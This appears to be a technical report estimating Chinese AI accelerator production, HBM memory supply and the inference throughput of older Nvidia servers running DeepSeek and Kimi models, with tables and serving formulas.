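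Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and was on course to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the 910C. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 800,000, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives 812,000.

Official forecasts had been far lower. McGuire notes that in June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. Part of the error may come from counting only what SMIC could produce, which would leave out the TSMC dies.

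Epoch AI works out what remained of the memory by subtracting the stacks in finished chips, including those lost in failed packages.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the stockpile | 13 million × 0.8 | 10.4 million stacks |
| Used in 910Bs | 300,000 × 4 ÷ 0.8 | 1.5 million stacks |
| Used in 910Cs | 610,000 × 8 ÷ 0.8 | 6.1 million stacks |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 10.4 − 1.5 − 6.1 | 2.8 million stacks |
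| 910Cs still to come | 2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 | 280,000 chips |

The last figure is sensitive to its inputs because it is a small difference between large numbers. The remaining memory would be enough for only 150,000 chips if the packaging yield were 70%, but for 410,000 if it were 90%.

The starting date matters even more, because Epoch AI subtracts only the chips Huawei made from late 2024 onwards. Patel and colleagues describe the 13 million as everything China had procured, which may include memory that went into Ascends earlier in 2024. Subtracting all the chips they count for 2024 and 2025, and treating the 2024 ones as 910Bs, leaves enough memory for about 60,000 more 910Cs. That fits their expectation that Huawei would run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025.

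### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. To get this total, it estimates each source of memory separately and matches it to a chip that can use it. The bandwidth shares below follow from its unit counts and the chips' specifications.

| Chip | Units | Source of memory | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Share of total bandwidth |
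|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 1.6 | 31% |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 3.2 | 36% |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 4.0 | 25% |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 4.0 | 8% |

The 950PR accounts for half the units but less than a third of the bandwidth. Chips with foreign HBM account for about a third of the units and 44% of the bandwidth, so Huawei's new decode capacity in 2026 still depended heavily on foreign memory.

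The 910C figure is higher than the 280,000 in the stockpile calculation because Epoch AI assumes that HBM smuggled in 2025 went into that year's 910Cs, which left enough stockpiled memory for another 150,000 chips. The old stacks could not have gone into the 950DT instead, because each of its four memory sites needs a faster stack of at least 24 gigabytes.

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures speculative. It estimated the amount of smuggled memory from the unusual revenue of two Samsung distributors, which analysts suspect of diverting HBM to China, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. But HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, according to sources in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. At $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would have bought a third as much memory, enough for 50,000 extra 910Cs instead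 of 150,000.

Sources disagree about the memory in the 950PR. Epoch AI thinks it resembles LPDDR, the cheaper memory used in phones and laptops, because its bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic for HBM. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* says a card built on the 950PR carries 112 gigabytes of HBM. Huawei uses the name HBM for memory of its own design and does not say who makes it, so both descriptions may refer to the same part. Epoch AI's reading is more plausible, because 750,000 cards with conventional HBM would need far more of it than anyone thinks Chinese factories produced in 2026.

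The 750,000 figure is also Huawei's production target, which the company may miss. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in total. That matches Epoch AI's median, but it is again the company's own expectation.

Shipments so far suggest a total somewhat below 1.5 million. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures in The Standard. To reach 1.5 million, it would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, an increase of more than 60%. That is possible, since Huawei planned full-scale shipments of the 950PR for those months.

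Huawei's revenue forecast is consistent with this. The company expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. At the 2025 average of about $9,300 per chip, that would be about 1.3 million chips. This is only a rough check, because the forecast came before a series of price rises and the mix of chips has changed.

The 950DT count is the weakest part of the estimate. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that by September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) per card, 20% to 50% above its price two months earlier. Even at the earlier price, 320,000 cards would have brought in $8 billion to $10 billion, leaving implausibly little of the expected revenue for 1.2 million other chips.

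There is also little sign of the Chinese HBM that 240,000 of the chips would need. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume, and it found no confirmed production at XMC, the smaller of the two suppliers in Epoch AI's estimate. Without those 240,000 chips, the 2026 total is about 1.26 million.

### What Chinese memory makers can supply

When the stockpile is gone, Huawei can make HBM-based chips only as fast as it can get Chinese or smuggled memory. Production of the 910C will probably end unless Huawei finds more of the older HBM stacks.

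China's main hope for domestic HBM is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), its largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary computer memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM. The table combines SemiAnalysis estimates of CXMT's HBM capacity, which Epoch AI uses, with estimates of its total capacity. The totals for 2025 and 2026 come from the investment bank Nomura, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Memory Blockade Springs A Leak* (2026). The 2028 total is a Morgan Stanley estimate reported in The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). The 2027 total follows from SemiAnalysis's estimate that HBM will take 13.1% of capacity.

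| End of year | CXMT's total capacity (wafers a month) | Capacity for HBM (wafers a month) | Huawei's assumed share of the HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 280,000 | 5,000 | – |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 75% |
| 2027 | about 420,000 | 55,000 | 70% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 65% |

HBM capacity grows twentyfold in three years on these figures. Multiplying a year-end monthly rate by twelve greatly overstates the number of chips made that year, because the factory reaches that rate only in December and Epoch AI assumes that finishing an accelerator takes five months from the start of its memory wafer. Adjusting for both cuts Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of Huawei chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

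If CXMT adds capacity evenly through each year, the same reasoning suggests that chips finished in 2027 would use about three and a half times as many wafers as those finished in 2026. At the same yield, that would be enough for roughly 800,000 of the 96-gigabyte 950DTs or 550,000 of the 144-gigabyte version. Both figures are probably too high, because 2026 production seems to have started later than Epoch AI assumed.

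Higher yield could change the result as much as new factories could. The Standard reported in October that CXMT planned to start making HBM3E, the generation before the newest, with only 20% to 30% of its output usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. According to Freedom Bunker, Morgan Stanley has since reported that mass production began in November at a yield of about 40%. Going from 25% to 40% raises usable output by 60% from the same number of wafers, and going from 25% to SK Hynix's 70% would nearly triple it.

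Stacking the memory may also hold CXMT back. Nomura says the planned opening of CXMT's HBM packaging plant in Shanghai has slipped from mid-2026 towards the end of the year.

CXMT's HBM3E might also be too slow for the 950DT to reach its advertised bandwidth, which requires 1 terabyte per second from each of the chip's four stacks. Top-grade HBM3E can deliver about 1.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. In tests, CXMT's version performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3.

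Huawei will also have to share CXMT's HBM. T-Head, Alibaba's chip-design unit, and Cambricon, a specialist AI chipmaker, are already testing CXMT's HBM3E, which is why Epoch AI lowers Huawei's share each year. YMTC, China's main maker of flash storage, could add to the supply. Nomura expects that it may switch some new production lines to DRAM and that it will develop HBM with Chinese packaging firms.

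Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, the chips it produced in 2028 would have the arithmetic capacity of just under 1 million H100s. That would be slightly fewer than a million chips, since Huawei's roadmap has the Ascend 960 doubling the performance of its predecessor, the 950, to about that of an H100. Their total memory bandwidth would equal that of 2.8 million H100s, up from 0.3 million in 2026. This ninefold rise in bandwidth is a better guide to growth in decode capacity than the roughly fourfold rise in the number of chips.

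### Why the forecasts disagree

Forecasts of Huawei's output in 2026 range from 240,000 chips to 2 million. Most of the spread comes from different assumptions about memory.

| Forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 805,000 (all sources) | 250,000–300,000 | – | – |
| Epoch AI, all memory sources | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – | – |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | – | 240,000 | – | just under 1 million |
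| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | – |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | – |

Patel and colleagues nearly agree with Epoch AI on how many chips Chinese HBM could support in 2026, but their headline figures differ by about 1.2 million. Huawei's 950PR accounts for 750,000 of that gap, and stockpiled and smuggled HBM account for the rest. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues dismissed slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for serving large models at scale. Huawei then built the 950PR around such memory for prefill, where bandwidth matters less, and China's largest technology companies ordered it.

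McGuire's cases start from public estimates rather than parts. The median case takes the high end of those estimates for 2025 and assumes continued growth, and the high case doubles every figure. The high case was right about 2025, when Huawei still had plenty of foreign memory, but its 4 million chips in 2027 would need a source of memory that nobody has identified.

Morgan Stanley expects Chinese designers to ship a combined 4.6 million accelerators in 2027 and 6.6 million in 2028, according to Freedom Bunker. The bank recently lowered both figures slightly. These figures are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese HBM. If Huawei's share of that memory supports just under a million chips in 2028, the whole supply supports about 1.5 million similar chips. For both Morgan Stanley and Epoch AI to be right, most of the 6.6 million accelerators would have to be smaller chips with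 little or no HBM, or contain smuggled memory. Multiplying 6.6 million by the bandwidth of a top Ascend chip would therefore greatly overestimate China's capacity.

### The other Chinese chipmakers

Huawei has made only about half of China's domestic accelerators. The table compares ChinaTalk's cumulative counts with shipments in 2025 and the first half of 2026. The 2025 figures come from the Chinese news site Guancha, as reported by Tom's Hardware. For the first half of 2026, only Huawei's figure is a published unit count. The others are IDC's rounded market shares multiplied by its total of 2.008 million accelerators, which includes Nvidia's.

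| Maker | Cumulative (ChinaTalk) | Shipped in 2025 | Shipped in first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 812,000 | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 265,000 | about 140,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 116,000 | about 80,000 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 116,000 | about 100,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 83,000 | about 60,000 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | – | – |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 53,000 | 49,000 | – |
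| MetaX | 25,000 | 66,000 | – |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | – | – |
| Biren | 12,000 | – | – |

ChinaTalk's Huawei total is about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Its counts for several smaller firms are out of date. The counts for Iluvatar, Moore Threads and Enflame stop around June 2025, and in 2025 alone MetaX appears to have shipped more than twice its listed total. ChinaTalk also leaves out a few firms, such as Tsingmicro and Sunrise, that have each shipped at least 10,000 chips but publish no usable specifications.

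IDC's figures also have gaps. The makers that The Standard names, together with Nvidia, account for about 81% of shipments in the first half of 2026. The remaining 375,000 or so chips came from AMD or smaller Chinese firms, but The Standard does not give a breakdown. It also reports that Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon supplied 95% of the 1.016 million accelerators that IDC does not class as GPUs, or about 965,000. Their individual shares add up to only about 890,000. Rounding explains only part of the difference, so the figures for individual makers could be off by several per cent.

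Nomura says the US rule of November 2026 also cut Chinese designers off from the overseas factories that had been making their chips. Some of the chips in the table therefore probably have foreign dies, and their Chinese designers will now compete with Huawei for SMIC's capacity as well as for CXMT's memory.

Most of these chips are much weaker than Huawei's. By ChinaTalk's count, the other makers have supplied 49% of the units but only 23% of the computing power. T-Head's 470,000 chips can do as much 8-bit arithmetic as about 70,000 H100s, while Huawei's 650,000 910Cs match about 500,000.

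Adding IDC's figures for the five largest makers to ChinaTalk's totals gives about 3.4 million Chinese-designed accelerators by mid-2026, including 1.8 million Ascends. This total leaves out recent sales by the smaller firms, and ChinaTalk and IDC may not count the same kinds of chip. The total already includes every 910C that Huawei had built from stockpiled parts and shipped by then. Stockpiled parts can add to it only if they are still in storage and Huawei has enough of each to finish a chip.

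## Working out tokens per second from a chip's specifications

A chip's specifications set an upper limit on how many tokens per second it can produce. The time a task spends on calculation is the arithmetic it needs divided by the chip's arithmetic rate, and the time it spends moving data is the amount of data divided by the chip's memory bandwidth. A chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so the task takes roughly as long as the longer of the two. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) bases its model of inference on this rule and corrects the model using measurements from real servers.

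This example compares three servers, one with eight A100s, one with eight H800s and one with eight H20s. Each runs DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, for users who send 8,000 tokens per request and get 1,000 back. Real requests are a little shorter on average, at about 6,000 tokens in and 800 out, according to usage data cited by Epoch AI.

In V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model, most parameters sit in separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion for each token. The server still has to keep all 284 billion in memory, because the next token may pass through any expert.

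### The formulas for prefill and decode

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| B | Batch size, the number of users the server handles at once | varies |
| P | Tokens in each user's input | 8,000 |
| R | Tokens in each reply | 1,000 |
| N | Parameters the model uses for each token | 13 billion |
| A | Operations per token spent on attention, the comparison with earlier tokens | about 3 billion |
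| W | Memory that all the parameters take up | about 150 GB |
| K | KV cache per user | about 34 MB |
| F | The server's arithmetic rate | see below |
| M | The server's memory bandwidth | see below |

Each parameter in use costs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The two stages then take:

prefill time = the longer of B × P × (2N + A) ÷ F and (W + B × K) ÷ M

decode time per token = the longer of B × (2N + A) ÷ F and (W + B × K) ÷ M

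The formulas differ only in the factor P, because each decode step covers one token per user instead of the whole input. (In prefill the server writes the KV cache, and in decode it reads it back.)

Three of the table's values are estimates. W lies between the sizes of two user-made four-bit versions of the model, 143 GB for *DeepSeek V4 Flash W4A16 FP8* and about 159 GB for *DeepSeek V4 Flash W4A8 FP8*. The estimate of A comes from the number and size of the model's layers. It is slightly too high for prefill, because most tokens there have fewer than 8,000 others before them.

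K comes indirectly from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a paper on the model's successor. The successor stores 890 bytes per token, about a quarter as much as V4-Flash, which must therefore store about 3.6 kilobytes. During decode the context grows from 8,000 to 9,000 tokens, so at the average length of 8,500 the cache takes up 31 MB. V4-Flash also keeps a fuller record of the latest 128 tokens, which adds about 3 MB. The formula counts all of this as reread for every new token, although V4-Flash reads only a selection.

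The server totals are eight times the figures in the specification table near the start of this report. A PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS.

| Server | Arithmetic rate | Memory bandwidth | Memory | Memory left after loading V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × A100 | 2.5 PFLOPS (FP16) | 16 TB/s | 640 GB | 490 GB |
| 8 × H800 | 15.8 PFLOPS (FP8) | 26.8 TB/s | 640 GB | 490 GB |
| 8 × H20 | 2.4 PFLOPS (FP8) | 32 TB/s | 768 GB | 618 GB |

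Arithmetic limits prefill on all three servers, even with a single user. One request needs 93 milliseconds of arithmetic on the A100 server, 15 on the H800 server and 98 on the H20 server. Reading the parameters takes less than 10 milliseconds on each.

Decode for a single user is limited by memory bandwidth instead. For each token, the H20 server needs about 12 microseconds for arithmetic but around 300 microseconds to read about 10 GB of parameters, so its arithmetic units are idle 96% of the time.

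### Batching and the crossover point

Serving more users at once reduces this waste, but the benefit takes more users to appear in a mixture-of-experts model because different users' tokens use different experts. V4-Flash sends each token to six of the 256 experts in a layer. If the choices were random, tokens from 64 users would together use about 78% of the experts, and tokens from 128 users about 95%. Beyond that, the server reads nearly all 150 GB each time it generates a token for every user, and adding users barely increases the amount it reads.

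Each extra user does add arithmetic. At some batch size the arithmetic takes as long as the data movement, and from then on a larger batch makes everyone wait longer without raising the server's total output. Setting the two halves of the decode formula equal gives the crossover:

crossover batch size = (W ÷ M) ÷ ((2N + A) ÷ F − K ÷ M)

At peak specifications, this is about 420 users for the H20 server, 990 for the A100 server and 9,900 for the H800 server. A server whose arithmetic is fast relative to its memory needs a very large batch to keep its arithmetic units busy. For the same reason, memory limits more of decode on the H100 than on the A100, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

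The crossover also depends heavily on the model. A model that uses all of its 13 billion parameters for every token would need as much arithmetic as V4-Flash but only about 6.5 GB of memory reads, so the A100 server would reach its crossover at around 40 users instead of 990. Mixture-of-experts models use little server time per token only when the operator has enough simultaneous users.

In practice, servers usually mix the two stages. While the memory is busy with one batch's decode, the idle logic can work through the next batch's input, a technique called chunked prefill. The time for a whole batch is then the longer of the total arithmetic and the total data movement:

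time per batch = the longer of B × (P + R) × (2N + A) ÷ F and R × (W + B × K) ÷ M

tokens per second = B × R ÷ time per batch

Epoch AI's example is a rack of 72 GB200s, which are Nvidia Blackwell chips, running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Each user adds about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic per request. Data movement takes 869 milliseconds for the batch plus half a millisecond per user, so arithmetic and data movement take the same time at 869 users.

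### Correcting the formulas with measurements

No server runs at its peak specifications. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 runs from InferenceX, a public benchmark by SemiAnalysis. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design as K2.6. The formulas overestimated speed about fivefold on average, though the gap was smaller at high output.

Epoch AI then added three corrections and chose the values that best fitted two measurements from each run, the wait for the first token and the time for each later one. The best fit was 65% of peak arithmetic, 30% of peak bandwidth and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth share is so low partly because it also has to account for the time chips spend passing data to each other, which the formulas leave out. With the corrections, decode becomes:

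decode time per token = the longer of B × (2N + A) ÷ 0.65F and (W + B × K) ÷ 0.30M, plus 5 ms

The corrections cut Epoch AI's estimate for the GB200 rack by 37%, from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. Nearly all of the drop comes from the arithmetic correction, because arithmetic limits the throughput of a rack with a large batch.

For the three older servers, the corrections reduce bandwidth more than arithmetic, so decode needs more users before arithmetic becomes the limit. This crossover rises to about 1,000 users for the H20 server and 2,900 for the A100 server. The H800 server never reaches a crossover, because each extra user adds 4.2 microseconds of cache reading and only 2.8 microseconds of arithmetic.

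### Why the H20 does well in decode

The next table gives corrected output for decode alone, as if other machines had already done the prefill.

| Users at once | 8 × A100 | 8 × H800 | 8 × H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 6,700 tokens/s | 10,300 tokens/s | 11,900 tokens/s |
| 1,000 | 23,100 tokens/s | 35,900 tokens/s | 41,400 tokens/s |
| 4,000 | 52,300 tokens/s | 98,600 tokens/s | 49,800 tokens/s |

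With 256 users, the H20 server outperforms the H800 server by 15% because its memory is faster, even though it has less than a sixth of the arithmetic rate. For each token, the H800 server needs 20 milliseconds to read the parameters and caches, while the H20 server needs 17. The arithmetic takes less than 1 millisecond on the H800 server and 5 milliseconds on the H20 server, but it finishes well before the reading does on both, so the H800's faster logic makes no difference.

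The H20 server loses its advantage with very large batches. At 4,000 users it is limited by its arithmetic speed and falls slightly behind even the A100 server. But each user would then get only about 12 tokens per second, so an operator who wanted a responsive service would put far fewer users on each server.

The picture changes again when each server does its own prefill. Suppose that users will accept 50 milliseconds between tokens, or 20 tokens per second. (Epoch AI assumes a minimum of 35, but the A100 server can't exceed 28 with a large batch.) The results for the full job of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out are:

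| Server | Users at once | Output, tokens/s | Limited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × A100 | 280 | 5,600 | arithmetic |
| 8 × H800 | 1,770 | 35,500 | arithmetic |
| 8 × H20 | 265 | 5,300 | arithmetic |

Input makes up eight-ninths of the tokens here, and the H20 is slow at processing input, so its server has slightly lower throughput than the A100 server and about 15% of the H800 server's. Estimating H20 capacity from bandwidth alone would overstate it many times over for this job.

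An operator can get more from H20s by pairing them with chips that are faster at arithmetic. If users accept 50 milliseconds between tokens, one H800 server doing prefill (processing the input) and one H20 server doing decode (generating the output) together produce about 44,000 tokens per second, compared with 41,000 if each server handles whole requests. At 25 milliseconds, the figures are about 42,000 and 17,000. By this estimate, a country gets more inference capacity from its H20s if it also has H800s or similar chips.

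### Chips that the corrections were not fitted to

Epoch AI did not fit its corrections to any of these three chips. SemiAnalysis's list of Nvidia data-centre chips for the latest version of InferenceX starts with the H200 and does not include the A100, H800 or H20. Epoch AI also used one set of values for all its runs, although it acknowledges some chips probably reach a higher share of their peak than others.

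The arithmetic correction matters most for the full job, because arithmetic limits all three servers. Each change of ten percentage points in efficiency changes the output by about 15%. The H20 could plausibly do better than 65%, since its memory can easily supply data as fast as its slow logic can process it. The A100 could well do worse, because programmers now write most new inference software for later chips. Nvidia's guide to running V4-Flash and the larger V4-Pro describes ready-made set-ups for the Hopper and Blackwell generations but none for the A100.

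*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) provides some evidence on the bandwidth correction. Chen timed decode on four Nvidia chips, using three small models and one user at a time. The typical run reached 27.5% of peak bandwidth on the A100, 26% on the H100 and 69% on the L4, a cheap card with less than a tenth of the H100's bandwidth.

Chen traced part of the gap to the time the host computer spends starting each small operation on the chip. Removing most of this delay sped up the H100 by 26% but the L4 by only 3%. The delay hardly changes with memory speed, so it takes up a larger share of the total time on a chip with faster memory.

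These results give no reason to expect the A100 to do much better than 30%. But they aren't a direct test of Epoch AI's figure, because Chen's percentages include the fixed delay that Epoch AI counts separately. If the H20 could reach 60% of its bandwidth, its decode output with 256 users would rise from 11,900 to 19,300 tokens per second, but its output for the full job would stay the same.

The 5-millisecond delay is probably a little too long for V4-Flash, which has 43 layers compared with Kimi's 61. Reducing it in proportion, to 3.5 milliseconds, would add about 7% to the H20 server's decode output with 256 users.

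Modelled figures can be far off even for new chips. Epoch AI checked a newer index of inference performance against a GB300 running Kimi K3 and measured only about half the predicted output, according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). A twofold error would not be surprising for the A100, H800 and H20, so measured throughput should replace these estimates wherever it exists.

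### Number formats

V4-Flash stores its experts in FP4 and most of its other parameters in FP8. The H800 and H20 have circuits for FP8 but not FP4, and the A100 has circuits for neither, so all three chips have to convert at least the FP4 parameters to another format before calculating with them.

This conversion makes V4-Flash usable on the A100, where it would otherwise be very slow. The model takes up 543 GB in 16-bit form, according to *DeepSeek V4 Flash W4A16 FP8*, which would leave the A100 server less than 100 GB for everything else. Reading 543 GB for every token would limit each user to about 8 tokens per second in a large batch, compared with 28 for the four-bit version.

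Even with the four-bit version, the A100 calculates at its 16-bit speed. Its INT8 rate is twice as high, which would raise the server's output for the full job from 5,600 to about 11,200 tokens per second. To use the INT8 rate, an operator would have to convert the model's calculations to INT8 and check that the answers had not become noticeably worse.

The figures for the H800 and H20 assume that the chips reach FP8 speed. *DeepSeek V4 Flash W4A8 FP8* reports a speed difference of only about 2% between eight-bit and 16-bit arithmetic on a pair of H200s, although eight-bit was expected to be about twice as fast. Memory may have been the limit in those tests, in which case the results are little evidence of prefill speed. If the software was the cause, the full-job figures for the H800 and H20 are about twice as high as they should be.

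The lack of FP4 circuits puts the older chips at surprisingly little disadvantage with this model. V4-Flash multiplies FP4 parameters by FP8 values, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that existing hardware does this no faster than ordinary FP8 arithmetic. A model that used FP4 for both would run up to three times as fast on a B300 but no faster on the older chips.

### Memory and long contexts

A server can only run models that fit in its memory. V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up about 800 GB at four bits per parameter. An H20 server has 768 GB and the other two have 640 GB each, so none of the three can hold even the parameters.

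The true ceiling is lower than a simple division suggests, because chips in a server often hold duplicate copies of some parameters. Jason (2026), in *Small by Design or by Default?*, gives a formula for this, in which d is the share of parameters that every chip must hold:

largest model = memory per chip ÷ (d + (1 − d) ÷ number of chips)

Jason assumes that d is 5% and that each parameter takes one byte, and gets a limit of 836 billion parameters for eight H200s. With four-bit parameters, the same formula gives about 950 billion for eight A100s or H800s and 1.1 trillion for eight H20s, before leaving any room for users' text. The real limit can be higher, because operators can also split the shared parameters between chips if they accept more traffic on the links. In V4-Flash, the parameters outside the experts divided between chips are also only about 2.5% of the total, half the share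 Jason assumes.

Jason argued in March 2026 that limits like these explained why Chinese developers kept their models below a trillion parameters. DeepSeek went well past that size with V4-Pro a few months later. Four-bit storage had halved the memory each parameter needed, and operators can spread one model over many servers.

The memory left after loading the model has to hold every user's KV cache. V4-Flash needs an unusually small cache for long texts. At 128,000 tokens of input, each user's cache takes up a little under half a gigabyte, so an A100 or H800 server has room for about 1,000 users.

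Kimi K2.6 is much harder to serve on the same hardware. Its parameters take up 500 GB at four bits, and its cache needs 35 kilobytes per token, or 4.5 GB for a user with 128,000 tokens. Only 31 such users fit on an A100 or H800 server, and 60 on an H20 server. Because each read of the parameters serves so few users, the A100 server would produce only a few hundred tokens per second in decode, roughly a tenth of what it could produce with 8,000-token inputs.

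Long contexts reduce the output of new chips too. Epoch AI estimates that the world's GB200s and GB300s at the end of 2025 could have served Kimi K2.6 at 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000-token inputs, but only 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. Compressing the cache, as DeepSeek has done, can help. But a forecast of a country's inference capacity that assumes short inputs could still be far too high if people there mostly run AI agents.

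### Links between chips and servers

The formulas ignore the links between chips, which matter because a token's experts are usually on other chips. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a rule for when a link is fast enough. Each visit to an expert requires some arithmetic and some data transfer, and the transfer can run in the background if it takes no longer than the arithmetic. For V4-Pro, the link is fast enough if the chip performs no more than 6,144 operations in the time the link takes to send one byte. The same calculation gives 4,096 for V4-Flash, whose experts are smaller.

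The rule affects only the H800 among the three servers. The table shows one-way link speeds, which are half the totals in the specification table.

| Chip | Link speed needed for V4-Flash at peak arithmetic | Link speed inside the server |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (FP16) | 76 GB/s | 300 GB/s |
| H800 (FP8) | 483 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
| H20 (FP8) | 72 GB/s | 450 GB/s |

At 200 GB/s, an H800 can run the expert layers at no more than 41% of its peak, instead of the 65% in Epoch AI's correction. The experts account for a little under half of V4-Flash's arithmetic, so the server's output would fall by about a fifth, from 35,500 to around 28,000 tokens per second. The actual loss may be smaller, since some tokens are already on the chip that holds the expert they need. The slower link, which Nvidia gave the H800 to satisfy the 2022 export rule, still reduces output even when the model fits in one server.

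Links between servers are much slower. Jason puts the combined speed of a network joining nine eight-chip H200 servers at about 4.5 TB/s, while the links inside a single 72-chip Blackwell rack carry 130 TB/s, 29 times as much. The server network provides about 62 GB/s per chip, which by DeepSeek's rule supports roughly 380 TFLOPS on V4-Pro. That is enough for an A100 or an H20, but it would limit an H800 to less than a fifth of its peak rate. Chips that compute more slowly lose less on a slow network because they produce less data to send.

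This applies to prefill and very large batches. In decode the messages are small, so the delay before each one arrives matters more than the speed of the link. V4-Pro has 61 layers, and each needs one exchange to send tokens to their experts and another to collect the results. Every 10 microseconds of delay per exchange adds about 1.2 milliseconds to each token. Jason estimates that a user of a model spread over several H200 servers might get between a fifth and a half of the 72-chip rack's speed.

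### The same server with larger models

A server bought in 2021 or 2023 keeps the same memory and bandwidth while developers release larger models. The table shows how this affects the three servers, assuming every model uses four bits per parameter. The last three columns give the highest speed each user could get in a large batch, using Epoch AI's corrections and leaving out the time to read caches.

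| Model | Parameters, total / per token | Size at 4 bits | 8 × A100, tokens/s per user | 8 × H800, tokens/s per user | 8 × H20, tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion / 13 billion | about 150 GB | 28 | 42 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion / 37 billion | 336 GB | 13 | 21 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion / 8–16 billion | 374 GB | 16 | 25 | 30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion / 32 billion | 500 GB | 9 | 15 | 18 |
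| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | 800 GB | does not fit | does not fit | does not fit |

With Kimi K2.6, the A100 server would generate text for each user at a third of the speed it would with V4-Flash, and only 140 GB would be left for caches. Serving fewer users at once would reduce the number of experts the server reads for each token, but it would also reduce total output. V4-Pro needs at least two servers for one copy of the model and almost four times as much arithmetic per token as V4-Flash.

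Newer hardware has a bigger advantage on the largest models, so a stock of old chips can fall behind even if none of them fails. Nvidia says that its GB300 racks can run up to 20 times as many V4-Pro agents per megawatt as the H200. On Epoch AI's newer index, one GB300 equals eight H200s for long agent tasks, a much wider gap than the one between their eight-bit arithmetic rates.

The decline isn't inevitable, because a larger model can need less arithmetic. V4.1-Flash needs two and a half times as much memory as V4-Flash, but it uses only 8 billion parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. (Its speeds in the table are higher than V3.2's because 196 billion of its parameters form a lookup table that the server rarely has to read.) For a request with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, it needs about a third less arithmetic than V4-Flash, leaving out attention. The H20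 server could therefore serve roughly 50% more users with V4.1-Flash, the newer and better model, than with V4-Flash. The A100 server's memory is too slow to serve V4.1-Flash in large batches at 20 tokens per second.

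## What older and Chinese chips deliver in real service

In real services, fast chips deliver much less than their specifications suggest, while slow chips come closer to theirs. The fullest public record for an older chip comes from DeepSeek, which released a day's figures for the H800 servers running its V3 and R1 models. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reports that the company used an average of 227 eight-chip servers, and 278 at the peak, in the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025. Users sent 608 billion tokens and received 168 billion, with each user receiving 20 to 22 tokens per second.

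DeepSeek split the servers between the two stages of inference, prefill and decode. That account lists throughput for "each H800" as 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill or 14,800 output tokens per second in decode, but Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives throughput per server. The daily totals show that the figures must be for whole servers. At those rates, reading 608 billion tokens in a day takes about 95 servers and producing 168 billion takes about 131, which together almost exactly match the average fleet.

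Output averaged about 8,600 tokens per second per server across all 227 servers, or 1,070 per chip. Multiplying 14,800 tokens per second by the whole fleet would overstate its output by more than 70%, because two-fifths of the servers were running prefill.

The input figure also needs correcting, because DeepSeek had already saved the KV cache for 56% of the input tokens and the chips did not have to process them again. The rest amount to about 4,000 tokens per second per chip. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, which means 74 billion operations, so an H800 in prefill was doing about 300 trillion useful operations per second, or 15% of its FP8 peak. The corrected formulas assume 65% and would have overestimated the fleet's prefill speed more than fourfold.

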